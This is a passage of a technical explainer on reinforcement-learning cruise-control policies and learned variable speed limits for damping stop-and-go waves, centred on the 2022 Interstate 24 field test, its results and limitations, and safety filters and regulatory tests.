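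The policy also had limits in simulation. At low speeds, it damped oscillations with periods of up to about 40 seconds, but at higher speeds it damped fewer short-period oscillations than the IDM did. Lichtlé and colleagues had expected the policy to miss slow waves spread over a long stretch of road, because a car's own sensors cannot detect them. The Speed Planner later supplied data on the road ahead.

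### From acceleration commands to cruise-control buttons

The team moved from version 4 to version 5 when it gained access to another car model, the Nissan Rogue, which it could control through the factory ACC. The new policy adjusted the maximum speed and the following gap, the same two settings a driver adjusts with the buttons. The dashboard shows the gap as one, two or three bars, which correspond to time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The factory system did the accelerating and braking.

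This gave the policy less control. The longest gap setting was 2.0 s, while the pilot cars had kept a gap of about 3 s. To open a longer gap, the policy had to set a speed below that of the car ahead. Once the AV caught up with a slower car, the factory ACC determined how the AV responded. All seven models that Gunter and colleagues tested amplified disturbances in that situation. If the Rogue's ACC does the same, the policy can damp a wave only by choosing a speed low enough that the car seldom catches up.

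The policy also lost its measurements of the car ahead. It received only a flag showing whether there was a car within about 80 m, although the factory ACC still used the distance for its own control. Jang and colleagues removed the distance so that the controller would work on as many types of vehicle as possible. Instead, the policy used the car's own speed, recent accelerations, current ACC settings and the Speed Planner's targets. Some of these inputs contain a little information about the car ahead. For example, a car that stays well below its set speed is probably stuck behind a slower one.

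In return, the cars kept their factory safety functions, and the team could equip nearly 100 of them instead of a few. The number mattered because a handful of AVs would be a negligible share of rush-hour traffic, however precisely each one drove. Hayat and colleagues kept direct control of acceleration in their test of a single RAV4. Their controller acted only while the driver had ACC switched on, so the driver used the usual controls.

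Training had to change as well. The simulator now needed an approximate model of the Rogue's ACC to convert settings into accelerations. The new reward was

$$r=1-c_1a^2-c_2(v-v_{\text{sp}})^2-\frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i-c_4P,$$

where $v_{\text{sp}}$ is the Speed Planner's target, $E_i$ is the fuel use of each of the $n$ cars in the simulated group, and $P$ is 1 when the gap is outside its limits and 0 otherwise. The distance to the leader still affected the reward through $P$, although the policy could not observe it. This is possible because only training uses the reward.

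### One policy below 60 mph and another above

The controller in the 100-car test combined two policies. Jang and colleagues compared each policy with the combination in simulated traffic with 4 per cent AVs. Without AVs, the average speed was 12 mph (19 km/h) in the bottleneck, 40 mph (65 km/h) in the traffic with waves and 72 mph (116 km/h) in free flow.

| Traffic | Policy | Fuel saved per mile | Change in throughput | Change in average speed |
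|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low-speed | 6.7% | +14.7% | +8.7% |
| Bottleneck | High-speed | 0.9% | +13.2% | +3.2% |
| Bottleneck | Combined | 2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Waves | Low-speed | 18.5% | +2.0% | −1.7% |
| Waves | High-speed | −1.4% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Waves | Combined | 17.5% | +1.7% | −2.1% |
| Free flow | Low-speed | 25.1% | +2.4% | −27.5% |
| Free flow | High-speed | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |
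| Free flow | Combined | 0.0% | +1.6% | +0.3% |

In free flow, the low-speed policy reduced the average speed from 72 to 52 mph. It cut fuel use by a quarter, but probably only because everyone drove more slowly, since free-flowing traffic has few waves to remove. Most of the other candidates, including ones that did not use reinforcement learning, also reduced speed, by 12 to 25 per cent. The team therefore used the low-speed policy only below 60 mph (97 km/h) and a separate high-speed policy above it. The high-speed policy did little except keep up with traffic, which is enough in free flow.

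In the bottleneck, the combined controller saved less than half as much fuel as the low-speed policy alone. The cars may have passed 60 mph in the faster parts of the trip, where the high-speed policy took over, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

The table gives figures for one of two versions of the Speed Planner. With the other version, the low-speed policy lost 34 per cent of its speed in free flow, but the combined controller cut fuel use by 23 per cent in traffic with waves. The headline improvement for version 5 is also 23 per cent, so it seems to describe a favourable case. The bottleneck and wave results each come from a single recorded trip. In another simulation of congested traffic, the combined controller raised fuel economy by 9.1 per cent.

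Such results can vary considerably from trip to trip. Lichtlé and colleagues tested an acceleration-based controller on six trips kept out of training, again with 4 per cent AVs. Fuel economy rose by 4 to 20 per cent without lane changes and by 6 to 15 per cent with them. Allowing lane changes cut the gain from 17 to 8 per cent on one trip but increased it on two others. With lane changes, throughput fell by 5 per cent on the trip with the largest fuel economy gain.

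### From the trained network to the car

The team exported the trained network from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. It ran on a small Raspberry Pi computer in each Rogue and exchanged data with the other programs through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework for passing messages between the parts of a robot. One of those programs read the car's speed and other data from the controller area network (CAN) bus, which connects the car's computers. A custom circuit board converted the neural network's commands into voltages that changed the ACC settings.

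Errors can enter at each of these steps. To check for them, Jang and colleagues gave the original network and the ROS version the same inputs and compared their outputs. ROS also records its messages, so developers could replay an earlier drive through a new version of the software. The pilot controller's designers blended two accelerations smoothly, instead of switching at 120 m, partly because the ONNX file format supported only a limited set of operations.

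One of the network's inputs, acceleration, did not come directly from the CAN bus. The software estimated it from speed readings taken every 0.1 s, by calculating the change between successive readings and averaging the last four results. The intermediate readings cancel, which leaves

$$a_t=\frac{v_{t+1}-v_{t-3}}{0.4}.$$

An error of 0.1 m/s in one speed reading would change a single acceleration estimate by 1 m/s², but it changes this average by at most 0.25 m/s². However, the average reflects the car's acceleration from about 0.2 s earlier.

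After test drives, the drivers' comments led the team to limit how far the speed setting could differ from the car's current speed. The setting had to lie between $\bar v-15$ and $\bar v+5$, where $\bar v$ is the car's average speed over the past second in miles per hour. A second limit then kept it between 20 and 73 mph. At 40 mph, for example, the policy could choose any setting from 25 to 45 mph.

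At 15 mph or less, these limits fixed the speed setting at 20 mph, because the first allowed no more than that and the second no less. The policy could then influence the car only through the gap setting. Traffic in the simulated bottleneck averaged 12 mph, so if those simulations did not include the limits, their results may overstate what the real cars could do there.

The test drives exposed many other bugs, and more faults appeared during the week of the 100-car test itself.

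### Other ways to cross the sim-to-real gap

Other researchers have also handed the details of acceleration and steering to a conventional controller. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025), the policy drives a simple virtual car, which the real car follows about 0.1 s behind. The real car copies the virtual one's acceleration and corrects for differences in position and speed:

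$$a_{\text{real}}=a_{\text{virtual}}+1.5\,\Delta x+1.0\,\Delta v.$$

The virtual car pauses for a step if the real car falls too far behind, and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead. The policy therefore needs no accurate model of the tyres, load or road surface.

The researchers tested the method on a closed 1.9 km route at up to 11 m/s, without retraining the policy on the real car. The error along the path averaged 6.8 cm and reached 50 cm as the car set off. But the car was following a recorded route, not another car. The method allows the real car to lag by up to 0.2 s, which is 2.2 m at the highest speed tested but 6 m at 30 m/s. A wave-damping policy would have to account for that distance when estimating its gap to the car ahead.

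A conventional controller helps only if it can carry out the policy's commands. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a framework for moving driving policies from simulation to real vehicles, a feedback controller carries out the commands. One policy had a collision rate of 85 to 95 per cent in its original training. With the feedback controller, the rate was still between about 45 and 85 per cent, because the controller could not reproduce the policy's abrupt commands. The Interstate 24 rewards penalised harsh acceleration for the sake of comfort and fuel economy, which should also have made the commands easier for a real car to follow.

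Another approach is to train the policy for many possible cars and roads. Domain randomisation does this by varying the simulator's parameters from run to run, so that the policy does not depend on one set of values. But a single policy may have to compromise between conditions that require different actions. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) adds a network that infers the current conditions from recent experience. The policy at first gives more weight to the worst outcomes it predicts, then becomes less cautious as the estimate of the conditions improves.

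In one of their tests, a wave-damping task, an AV followed a human driver. Their policy reduced the variation in speed to 47 per cent of the leader's, compared with 60 per cent for domain randomisation and 92 per cent for a standard car-following formula. Its average safety cost was 16.8, below the limit of 20, while that of domain randomisation was 21.6. However, domain randomisation had a higher average reward, and the rewards of both methods varied widely.

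The stage that Han and Feng call deployment took place in 64 new simulated environments, not on a road. Their theoretical safety result assumes that real conditions fall within the range the simulator covered in training. A designer would need road data to check that assumption, especially for the behavior of other drivers.

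## What happened when learned controllers drove in rush-hour traffic?

From 14 to 18 November 2022, CIRCLES tested its learned controllers on Interstate 24 during the morning rush hour. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Temple and Rutgers-Camden universities ran the test in coordination with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department. The project aimed to cut the fuel use of all vehicles in traffic considerably by controlling a small share of them, according to the US energy department's record *CIRCLES*.

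Most of the cars were Nissan Rogues, and some Toyotas ran other controllers. Of the 702 people who answered the call for drivers, 308 passed the checks and 170 attended the training, which was enough to keep 100 cars on the road at a time. Jang and colleagues describe two routes from the same base. About two thirds of the drivers took a route of 7.2 miles each way and used the second or third lane from the left. The rest took a 6.6-mile route and used the fourth lane. Both groups drove laps between about 6:30 and 9:30 am. The learned controller normally acted only on the westbound side, where the morning jams form, so cars did not smooth traffic on the return trip.

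Hayat and colleagues, who tested their own controller during the same week, expected AVs to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic, while the simulations had assumed 4 per cent. About 32 human drivers follow each AV at 3 per cent, and about 99 at 1 per cent. In the worst simulated case, each driver enlarged a slow oscillation by 1 per cent. If real drivers do the same, each AV must shrink the oscillation by about a quarter just to cancel the growth when AVs make up 3 per cent of traffic, and by about 60 per cent when they make up 1 per cent.

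### A central planner and a policy on each car

The project's overview article, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, describes a two-layer control system. The upper layer, the Speed Planner, sent target speeds from a central server over the mobile phone network. The lower layer was the controller on each car.

The Speed Planner started with road speeds from the traffic-data company INRIX, which were about three minutes old. The server combined them with reports from the AVs to estimate the state of the traffic, then calculated a target speed for each part of the road.

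Hayat and colleagues describe one method that is meant to spread a jam's cars over a longer stretch of road. For example, if one kilometre of a lane holds 60 cars and the four kilometres behind it hold 15 each, spreading the 120 cars evenly would put 24 in each kilometre, just below the 25 or so at which motorway traffic tends to break down. The planner tests speeds for the AVs, predicts the resulting density with a traffic model, and adjusts the speeds to bring the density closer to the level at which the road carries the most cars per hour.

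Each car fetched the latest target for its own position and a recommended maximum gap. Below 60 mph, its policy also used the targets for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead.

Each car chose its own actions and sent no messages to the others, but it could still affect them indirectly because it sent reports to the server that set every car's targets.

### Five mornings

The researchers used most of the fleet for each day's main test and a few cars to try out changes for the next day.

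| Day | Main fleet | Trial cars | Faults that the researchers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 Nissans on factory ACC | 5 with learned control | Slow response to ACC commands; no targets or only default ones from the planner; unreliable direction check; speed setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 with learned control | None |
| Wednesday | More than 80 with learned control westbound | 10 with learned control in both directions | Some eastbound positions identified as westbound; planner's server offline for about 10 minutes |
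| Thursday | More than 80 with learned control | 10 with a fix for the server fault | Planner's server slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 with learned control | None | None |

The direction check was needed to keep the controller off on the eastbound side. The original version compared successive satellite readings of a car's position and treated the car as westbound if its latitude was not falling. This often failed in jams, because a stationary car's measured position drifts slightly and its latitude can appear to fall. The final version compared each position with a map of the westbound road and used the majority result of the last ten comparisons.

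Thursday's fault came from a database query that needed increasing computing time as the week went on. On Friday the server ran the query at intervals and sent the cars the stored result, so it responded more than 100 times faster.

The cars could drive without the server because each had its own policy and factory ACC. But from Wednesday, the software allowed learned control only if the server permitted it and the car was not on a side street. An outage could therefore have stopped a car's learned control as well as its target speeds. Jang and colleagues do not report whether this happened during Wednesday's ten-minute outage.

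The listed faults all arose in the software and connections around the neural network, not in the network itself. Training in simulation had not used these parts. Friday was the only morning when the whole fleet ran the complete system without a listed fault.

### What the cameras recorded

Along 4.2 miles of the route, 276 cameras on tall poles filmed every lane from 6 to 10 am. Software extracted each vehicle's path from the video, producing about 600,000 trajectories each morning. Most were fragments of trips, because matching a vehicle from one camera to the next is difficult and bridges hide part of the road. The average trajectory lasted 18 seconds and covered 311 m, less than a twentieth of the filmed stretch. About 1 per cent of the data points came from AVs.

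The cameras could not measure fuel use, so the researchers assigned each vehicle to one of six classes and estimated how much fuel it used from its speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road.

Jang and colleagues then looked for signs that traffic was smoother just behind an AV. Using the data from 7 to 9 am on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, they sorted vehicles into 50 m bands by their distance from the nearest AV ahead with its controller switched on. Each band held more than 2.5 million data points. Variation in speed and estimated fuel use both rose steadily with distance behind the AV.

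A further comparison used data from Friday between 7 and 8 am. The researchers plotted speed against acceleration and kept the slower group of points, below 23 m/s (83 km/h), where the waves were. They measured the size of this group by the determinant of its covariance matrix:

$$\det\Sigma=\sigma_v^2\,\sigma_a^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

Here $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of speed and acceleration, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The result was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind an AV and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind.

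That is a difference of 29 per cent, but the formula multiplies two variances, which makes changes look large. If the standard deviations of speed and acceleration fell by the same proportion and their correlation stayed the same, each was only about 8 per cent lower near the AV. The combined figure does not separate the contribution of speed from that of acceleration.

### Why this does not establish a network-wide saving

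Calculating how much fuel the AVs saved requires knowing how much the same traffic would have used without them. Jang and colleagues say they did not have this figure, and that traffic varied too much from day to day to use another day as a baseline. They call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

The researchers nevertheless compare some days. On Tuesday, speeds formed two clear clusters, at about 10 and 30 m/s, which they interpret as the slow and fast parts of stop-and-go waves. On Friday, the clusters were less distinct, and the range of speeds and accelerations was smaller after they removed the most extreme 1 per cent of points. But Tuesday's bad weather could have changed how everyone drove, and although the researchers treat Tuesday as a day without AVs, their schedule lists eight cars with learned control. Monday is also a poor baseline because its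 fleet ran factory ACC, which can amplify waves.

The researchers also compare the speed distributions inconsistently. In the main text, they say the variance was smaller on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but in the caption to Friday's chart, they say the standard deviation was higher than Tuesday's and count that as a sign of smoothing.

Comparing vehicles near and far from an AV on the same mornings avoids the differences between days. One problem is that vehicles close behind an AV also drove more slowly on average, which the researchers expected because an AV opens a gap by slowing down for a while. The fuel figures are rates per second, so a lower rate near the AVs does not show that a trip took less fuel. A slower car can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 0.80 g of fuel per second at 10 m/s uses 80 g per kilometre. If it slows to 9 m/s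 and its fuel use falls to 0.76 g per second, it uses 84 g per kilometre.

The pattern could appear even if the AVs had no effect. If they make up 2 per cent of a lane's traffic, they are on average about 1 km apart in slow traffic at 10 m/s, where each car takes up about 19 m of road. At 30 m/s, where each car takes up about 49 m, they are almost 2.5 km apart. Vehicles close behind an AV are therefore more likely to be in dense, slow traffic, where engines burn less fuel per second. Leaving out speeds above 23 m/s reduces this bias in the Friday comparison but does not remove it, because the remaining speeds still range from zero to 23 m/s. The same analysis of Monday's cars on factory ACC would help to show how much of the pattern arises without learned control.

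The results also do not show how much each of the two layers contributed. The three-day averages include both Thursday, when many cars may have received target speeds late or not at all, and Friday, when the server worked. A difference between those days could have come from central guidance, but it could equally have come from different traffic.

A web page on the planner, *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, reports a larger effect, with traffic density falling by 8 per cent overall and by 52 per cent while congestion was forming at bottlenecks. It does not explain the baseline or the method. Lower density is also ambiguous, because density is flow divided by speed. An 8 per cent fall could mean that traffic moved about 9 per cent faster at the same flow, or that 8 per cent fewer cars arrived and speed did not change.

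*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses later data from the same cameras, covering nine weeks of weekday mornings from May to July 2024 but excluding holidays with light traffic and days with major disruptions. The study generated more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from these data, with a speed for every second, as its emissions model required. It examines how much pollution smoother traffic could avoid, not how much the AVs avoided in 2022, but its data give a far broader picture of ordinary waves than data from one rainy Tuesday.

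### One car with a hand-written rule

One of the Toyotas provided more direct evidence of a damped wave. On the Wednesday of the test week, Hayat and colleagues drove a RAV4 with a hand-written controller that set the car's acceleration directly. The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest.

The first is a safety limit. It keeps the car below the highest speed from which it could still stop if the leader braked as hard as possible:

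$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{2b\left(s-s_0+\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}\right)}.$$

Here $s$ is the gap, $s_0$ a safety distance, $v_l$ the leader's speed, and $b$ and $b_l$ the maximum braking rates of the AV and the leader. For example, with a 30 m gap, a 5 m safety distance, a leader driving at 10 m/s and maximum braking of 5 m/s² for both vehicles, the limit is 18.7 m/s. The proof that this rule prevents collisions assumes that the AV starts at a safe distance and that nobody makes an unsafe lane change.

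Another part of the controller adjusts the car's speed towards a target. When the car has only its own sensors, the target is the leader's average speed over roughly one wave, plus a little extra when the gap is long. The controller can also use the Speed Planner's target when one is available. The remaining part responds to the leader's braking with the gentlest deceleration that would still avoid a collision if the leader kept slowing at the same rate until it stopped.

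The radar stopped detecting the leader several times. If the controller had kept using the leader's last known speed, a low estimate could have made the AV drive too slowly, so that the gap grew and the leader stayed out of radar range. The controller therefore slowly increased its estimate of the gap while the signal was missing, which let the AV speed up until the radar detected the leader again.

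The published results come from a 9.33 km stretch of the four-lane road between 8:10 and 8:50 am. The AV drove in the third lane from the left and met a stop-and-go wave. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 m ahead of the AV and 9.4 m²/s², or 52 per cent lower, among those up to 400 m behind. The standard deviation was 31 per cent lower behind the AV, at 3.1 m/s compared with 4.4 m/s ahead.

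The benefit faded further back:

| Vehicles behind the AV included in the comparison | Change in speed variance from the 1,400 m in front |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

In their introduction, Hayat and colleagues write that variance was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 km behind the AV, which doesn't match the figures in their table. The reduction of about half reached only 600 m behind the AV. The 1.4 km in their main result is the distance they measured in front of it.

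If each car takes up about 20 m, 600 m holds about 30 cars. When 3 per cent of cars are AVs, about 32 human drivers separate one AV from the next in a lane, so each calm stretch would almost reach the next AV. At 1 per cent, waves would have room to form again. This is a rough estimate from a single wave, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that 3 per cent is a much easier share to work with than 1 per cent.

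This comparison is stronger than the one for the whole fleet because the cars in front and behind met the same wave. The researchers also found that in the leftmost lane, which had no AVs, the wave continued through the whole stretch instead of fading by itself. But the main result covers only one car and one wave, and more than 80 other AVs were on the interstate that morning. The results also concern only variation in speed, not fuel, travel time or throughput.

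The driving was not always fully automatic. The controller could be switched on only above 20 mph (32 km/h). If a close cut-in or hard braking ahead switched it off in slower traffic, the driver followed its commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat who watched a computer. The trial therefore tested the driving rule more thoroughly than the car's ability to follow it unaided in a jam.

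### Later work on calming traffic with one vehicle

*Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026), published in September by the German science news service idw, again raised the idea that a single car can calm traffic. That claim refers to earlier findings and applies only under certain conditions, and the report does not add a new road trial. The research it describes uses a driving simulator at Fraunhofer ITWM, an institute for industrial mathematics, to study how human drivers, driver assistance and automated cars together affect the flow of traffic. Benjamin Seibold, who also worked on the Interstate 24 test, is a guest researcher there.

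*Traffic jam dissipation capability of human drivers in comparison to intelligently controlled vehicles* (Reinhard, Baumgart and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, reports an experiment in which 30 people and several automated controllers each tried to clear a jam on a simulated single-lane ring. The controllers succeeded more consistently and kept average speeds relatively high during the jam, but they took about as long as the average person to stabilise the traffic. Their main advantage was reliability, since some human strategies worked well and others were counterproductive. As on the Arizona track, the ring had no lane changes and gave one car unusual influence over the rest.

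Another approach, called jam-absorption driving, sends out a dedicated car to meet each jam. The car slows down before the wave reaches it, which opens a gap, and then accelerates away as the wave dissolves. *Transforming Policy-Car Swerving for Mitigating Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (He, 2026) describes most existing strategies of this kind as impractical and proposes a more practical version.

### Learned speed limits on overhead signs

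Interstate 24 also has a learned controller that needs no equipment in the cars. Since 8 March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has set the variable speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of the road. It runs day and night and chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign every 30 seconds. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first such system on a real road.

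Every sign uses a copy of the same network, another case of parameter sharing. The network's inputs are the speed of traffic and the share of time that vehicles occupy the detection zone, both at the sign's own roadside sensor and at the next one upstream. It also receives the limit planned for the next sign downstream, much as a car in CACC receives the command of the car ahead. The program chooses limits one sign at a time, starting furthest downstream, so each choice can take account of the previous one.

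Observation is therefore local, but all the computation runs in software connected to the regional traffic management centre. The Interstate 24 cars instead used data about the whole road and did the computation on board. Centralising the computation is easier for signs, which stay in one place and already have a single operator. Losing the connection to a sign also cannot affect a car's brakes or steering.

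The researchers trained the policy jointly on eight speed-limit signs along seven simulated miles, then tested it on 34 signs without further training. They assumed only 5 per cent of drivers would deliberately obey the limits, although those drivers also slow the people behind them. The reward favoured low limits in congestion, a gradual reduction on the approach to a jam, and high limits when traffic allowed.

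Four rules restrict what the signs can show:

| Requirement | How the software enforces it |
|---|---|
| A limit may exceed the one at the next sign ahead by at most 10 mph | It removes higher limits from the options before the policy chooses |
| Limits must stay close to the actual speed of traffic | It adjusts some choices of 30 and 70 mph towards the measured speed |
| Some stretches have a maximum below 70 mph | It caps the limit |
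| No single sign may show a higher limit than both its neighbours | It replaces the limit with that of one neighbour |

The rule about matching the traffic's speed restricts the system's ability to damp waves. To damp a wave, a sign may need to slow drivers well before they reach the wave, while the traffic around them is still moving fast. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule prevents more unusual wave-damping designs. The operator accepted this because drivers can easily understand a limit that matches what they see. The system therefore serves mainly to warn drivers of slower traffic ahead.

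An algorithm called SPECIALIST controlled other signs to target traffic waves directly. It was based on a model of the waves instead of learning, and ran on 14 km of the A12 motorway in the Netherlands. It resolved nearly 80 per cent of the waves for which it was activated, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

The same article covers the learned system's first six months, when it made 34 million decisions. Up to 98 per cent of the policy's choices needed no correction, but that figure includes quiet hours and leaves out signs with a lower maximum limit, where the cap takes effect whenever traffic is light. At the busiest times, the share needing no correction was 93 per cent westbound and 86.5 per cent eastbound. With all signs included, the westbound share for the whole day was 81 per cent.

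The percentages also count a choice as the policy's own when the software had already limited it to permitted options. They measure how often the policy obeyed the remaining rules, not whether its choices improved traffic. In 2024, the researchers had found that the real and simulated traffic data differed more from each other than either set varied internally. They took the low rate of corrections as evidence that the policy coped with this gap between simulation and real traffic.

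Comparisons with the rule-based program that previously controlled the signs provide more useful evidence. The learned policy warned correctly of slower traffic 88.6 per cent of the time, a 14 per cent improvement, and gave false warnings 1.6 per cent of the time. The researchers also identified 546 unusual jams, such as those caused by crashes, between January and June 2024. The learned policy responded to these within a minute on average, with 75 per cent less delay than the older program. The traffic management centre also logged 337 of these jams, and its reports came on average more than nine minutes after the jams started.

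For the first part of that period, until 8 March, the policy received live data and produced speed limits, but the signs did not display them. This let the researchers measure its response time before it could affect any driver. Later versions of the software go through about a month of similar testing, followed by acceptance tests with the road operator's own system. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this process, whereas the team running the 100-car test had to fix faults from one morning to the next.

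In preliminary figures, Zhang and colleagues report a 26 per cent lower crash rate and a 50 per cent lower rate of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one. They compare the system with earlier periods that had no variable limits, so the figures do not measure how much the learned policy added to what the older program could have achieved. Variable limits can reduce crashes without any learning, and a study in Belgium found 18 per cent fewer injury crashes after they were introduced. A comparison between years can also pick up other changes, such as those in traffic, weather or roadworks.

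## What must be shown and agreed before daily use on public roads?

A learned controller sets the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 every day, within bounds that the road authority chose. The learned car controllers drove for five mornings, with researchers on hand to fix faults. Before ordinary owners could use such a car controller, its maker would have to show that it stays safe in situations its designers did not foresee. Carmakers, road authorities and drivers would also have to agree on how different controllers share a road and who is responsible when one fails.

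### Limits and filters around the network

The simplest safeguard is a fixed rule that limits the network's commands, like the one that kept the speed setting close to the car's recent speed in the 100-car test. Ordinary code applies the rule to the network's output, so the limit holds whatever the network does. But the rule restricts only one command at a time. In the test, the limit moved with the car's speed, so a faulty network could still have slowed a car from 70 mph to 20 mph in small steps.

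Such a limit also takes no account of the gap. A safety filter does, and it changes the network's command only when that command would make the gap unsafe. One common type uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A simple choice for a car following another is

$$h=s-s_0-Tv,$$

where $s$ is the gap, $s_0$ a standstill distance, $T$ the shortest permitted time gap and $v$ the car's speed. The filter lets $h$ fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

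$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the car may approach the edge. If $v_l$ is the leader's speed and $a$ the car's own acceleration, $h$ changes at the rate $v_l-v-Ta$, so the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

$$a\le\frac{v_l-v+\alpha h}{T}.$$

With $s_0=5$ m, $T=1$ s and $\alpha=0.5$ per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at 18 m/s, has $h=5$ m and an acceleration limit of 0.5 m/s². If the network outputs 0.3 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged. If the output is 1 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.5 m/s². At the same speeds but a gap of 26 m, the limit is −1.5 m/s², so the car must brake regardless of the network's output. As long as the car keeps to the limit, $h$ cannot reach zero, and the proof of this does not depend on what the network has learned.

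It does depend on the brakes. If the car is closing at 10 m/s when $h$ is almost zero, the limit is about −10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. A better choice of $h$ compares stopping distances:

$$h=s-s_0+\frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Here $b$ and $b_l$ are the maximum braking rates of the car and its leader. This $h$ is positive exactly when the car is below the safe speed that Hayat and colleagues used in their test on Interstate 24. If the leader may brake at its maximum at any moment, the limit becomes

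$$a\le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

At $h=0$ this requires full braking but never more, so the car can always comply. However, the filter is too cautious. With $\alpha=1$, $b=b_l=5$ m/s² and $s_0=5$ m, a car 30 m behind its leader at 25 m/s may not accelerate at all, even if the leader is driving steadily. The filter could be less cautious if it used the leader's actual acceleration, which CACC supplies, but its guarantee would then depend on the radio.

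Real brakes also respond late. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) have a separate physics-based controller take over before the system reaches its safety limit, to allow for computing time, message delays and slow actuators. This backup keeps control until the system is well inside the safe region, and the learned controller trains on the backup's actions. The researchers tested the design on a four-legged robot and a cart balancing a pole, but not in traffic.

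Mao and colleagues also point out that a backup controller's guarantee weakens when its model of the system is wrong, as it may be in unpredictable conditions such as freezing rain. If a filter is designed for braking at 5 m/s² and the road allows only 2.5 m/s², a car approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s needs 125 m to stop instead of the expected 62.5 m. A filter can also fail together with the network if both use the same radar. If the radar loses the leader on a bend, as the pilot cars' radar could, a filter with no other data treats the road as clear.

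Even a perfect filter of this kind can prevent only collisions with the car ahead. It cannot prevent a collision when another driver cuts in too close, and each time it brakes, it may create a new disturbance for the cars behind. Its maker should therefore record how often it intervenes. If it intervenes every few minutes in dense traffic, the car's behavior depends heavily on the filter, and tests of the network alone are of little use.

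### Checking the network itself

A mathematical check can also cover the network. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit is either off or on, and for any pattern of off and on units, the network reduces to a linear formula. A program can work through the patterns and confirm that the network follows a rule such as "if the gap is below 10 m and the closing speed above 5 m/s, brake by at least 2 m/s²".

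The number of patterns limits this method. A network with six hidden units, like the smaller one that smoothed traffic on the simulated ring, has at most 64 patterns. A network with 175, like the one for several AVs, could have about $5\times10^{52}$. Checking programs can rule out most patterns in groups, but the work still tends to grow steeply with the size of the network, which is a good reason to keep a policy small.

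The same check could cover string stability, because the three responses used in the string test are constant within each pattern. A program could test every steady speed in a chosen range, as long as the policy has no memory and the calculation allows for the car's own lag. This would be stronger evidence than a simulation of five cars in a line, but it would apply only to the network. It would not show that the radar readings are right or that the designers chose the right rules to check.

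### What track and road tests can show

Physical tests cover the sensors, software and brakes together. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out detailed tests for systems that both steer and control speed while a driver supervises. In one cut-in test, the car drives at 120 km/h and another moves in front of it at 70 km/h. When the other car completes its lane change, the gap is about 21 m and a collision is 1.5 seconds away. A car that started braking only then would have to brake at 4.6 m/s² to avoid the collision. The failsafe in the earlier Interstate 24 controllers braked at 3 m/s², so it would have had to start braking about 0.8 seconds sooner.

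In the cut-out test, the leader swerves into the next lane three seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, and the follower must respond to that vehicle. Training a policy behind a replayed leader that never changes lanes does not include this situation. The 2024 text does not specify a test in which the leader brakes hard in the follower's lane, although the approval authority may add tests. A wave-damping controller should be tested under such braking at every gap it can set.

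The authority may also introduce faults deliberately to check that the system detects a blocked or misaligned sensor, warns the driver, and withdraws its help gradually if that is safe. A learned policy needs further tests in which the radar fails for a second or two, because a brief loss may not trigger a fault warning but can still change the network's behavior.

Such tests show that a car can handle a situation, but not how often it fails. Each basic test runs at least twice, with a third run if one fails, and two successes are enough. If a system fails a fraction $q$ of the time, its chance of passing is

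$$(1-q)^2(1+2q).$$

A system that fails one run in five would pass the test about 90 per cent of the time. The regulation also requires the maker to pass an audit and monitor its cars after sale.

Showing that a failure is rare takes a lot of driving. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a fault occurs less than once per million kilometres, a fleet has to drive about three million kilometres without that fault occurring. A hundred cars each driving 100 km a day would need 300 days. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the maker retrains the network.

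Simulation can fill part of this gap. The regulation recommends accepting virtual tests if the maker shows that the simulator suits the purpose and reproduces real data accurately enough. The Interstate 24 simulator might meet those conditions for ordinary car-following. It would be much harder to justify for cut-ins, because its replayed lead car did not respond to the traffic around it.

### What the current standards and rules require

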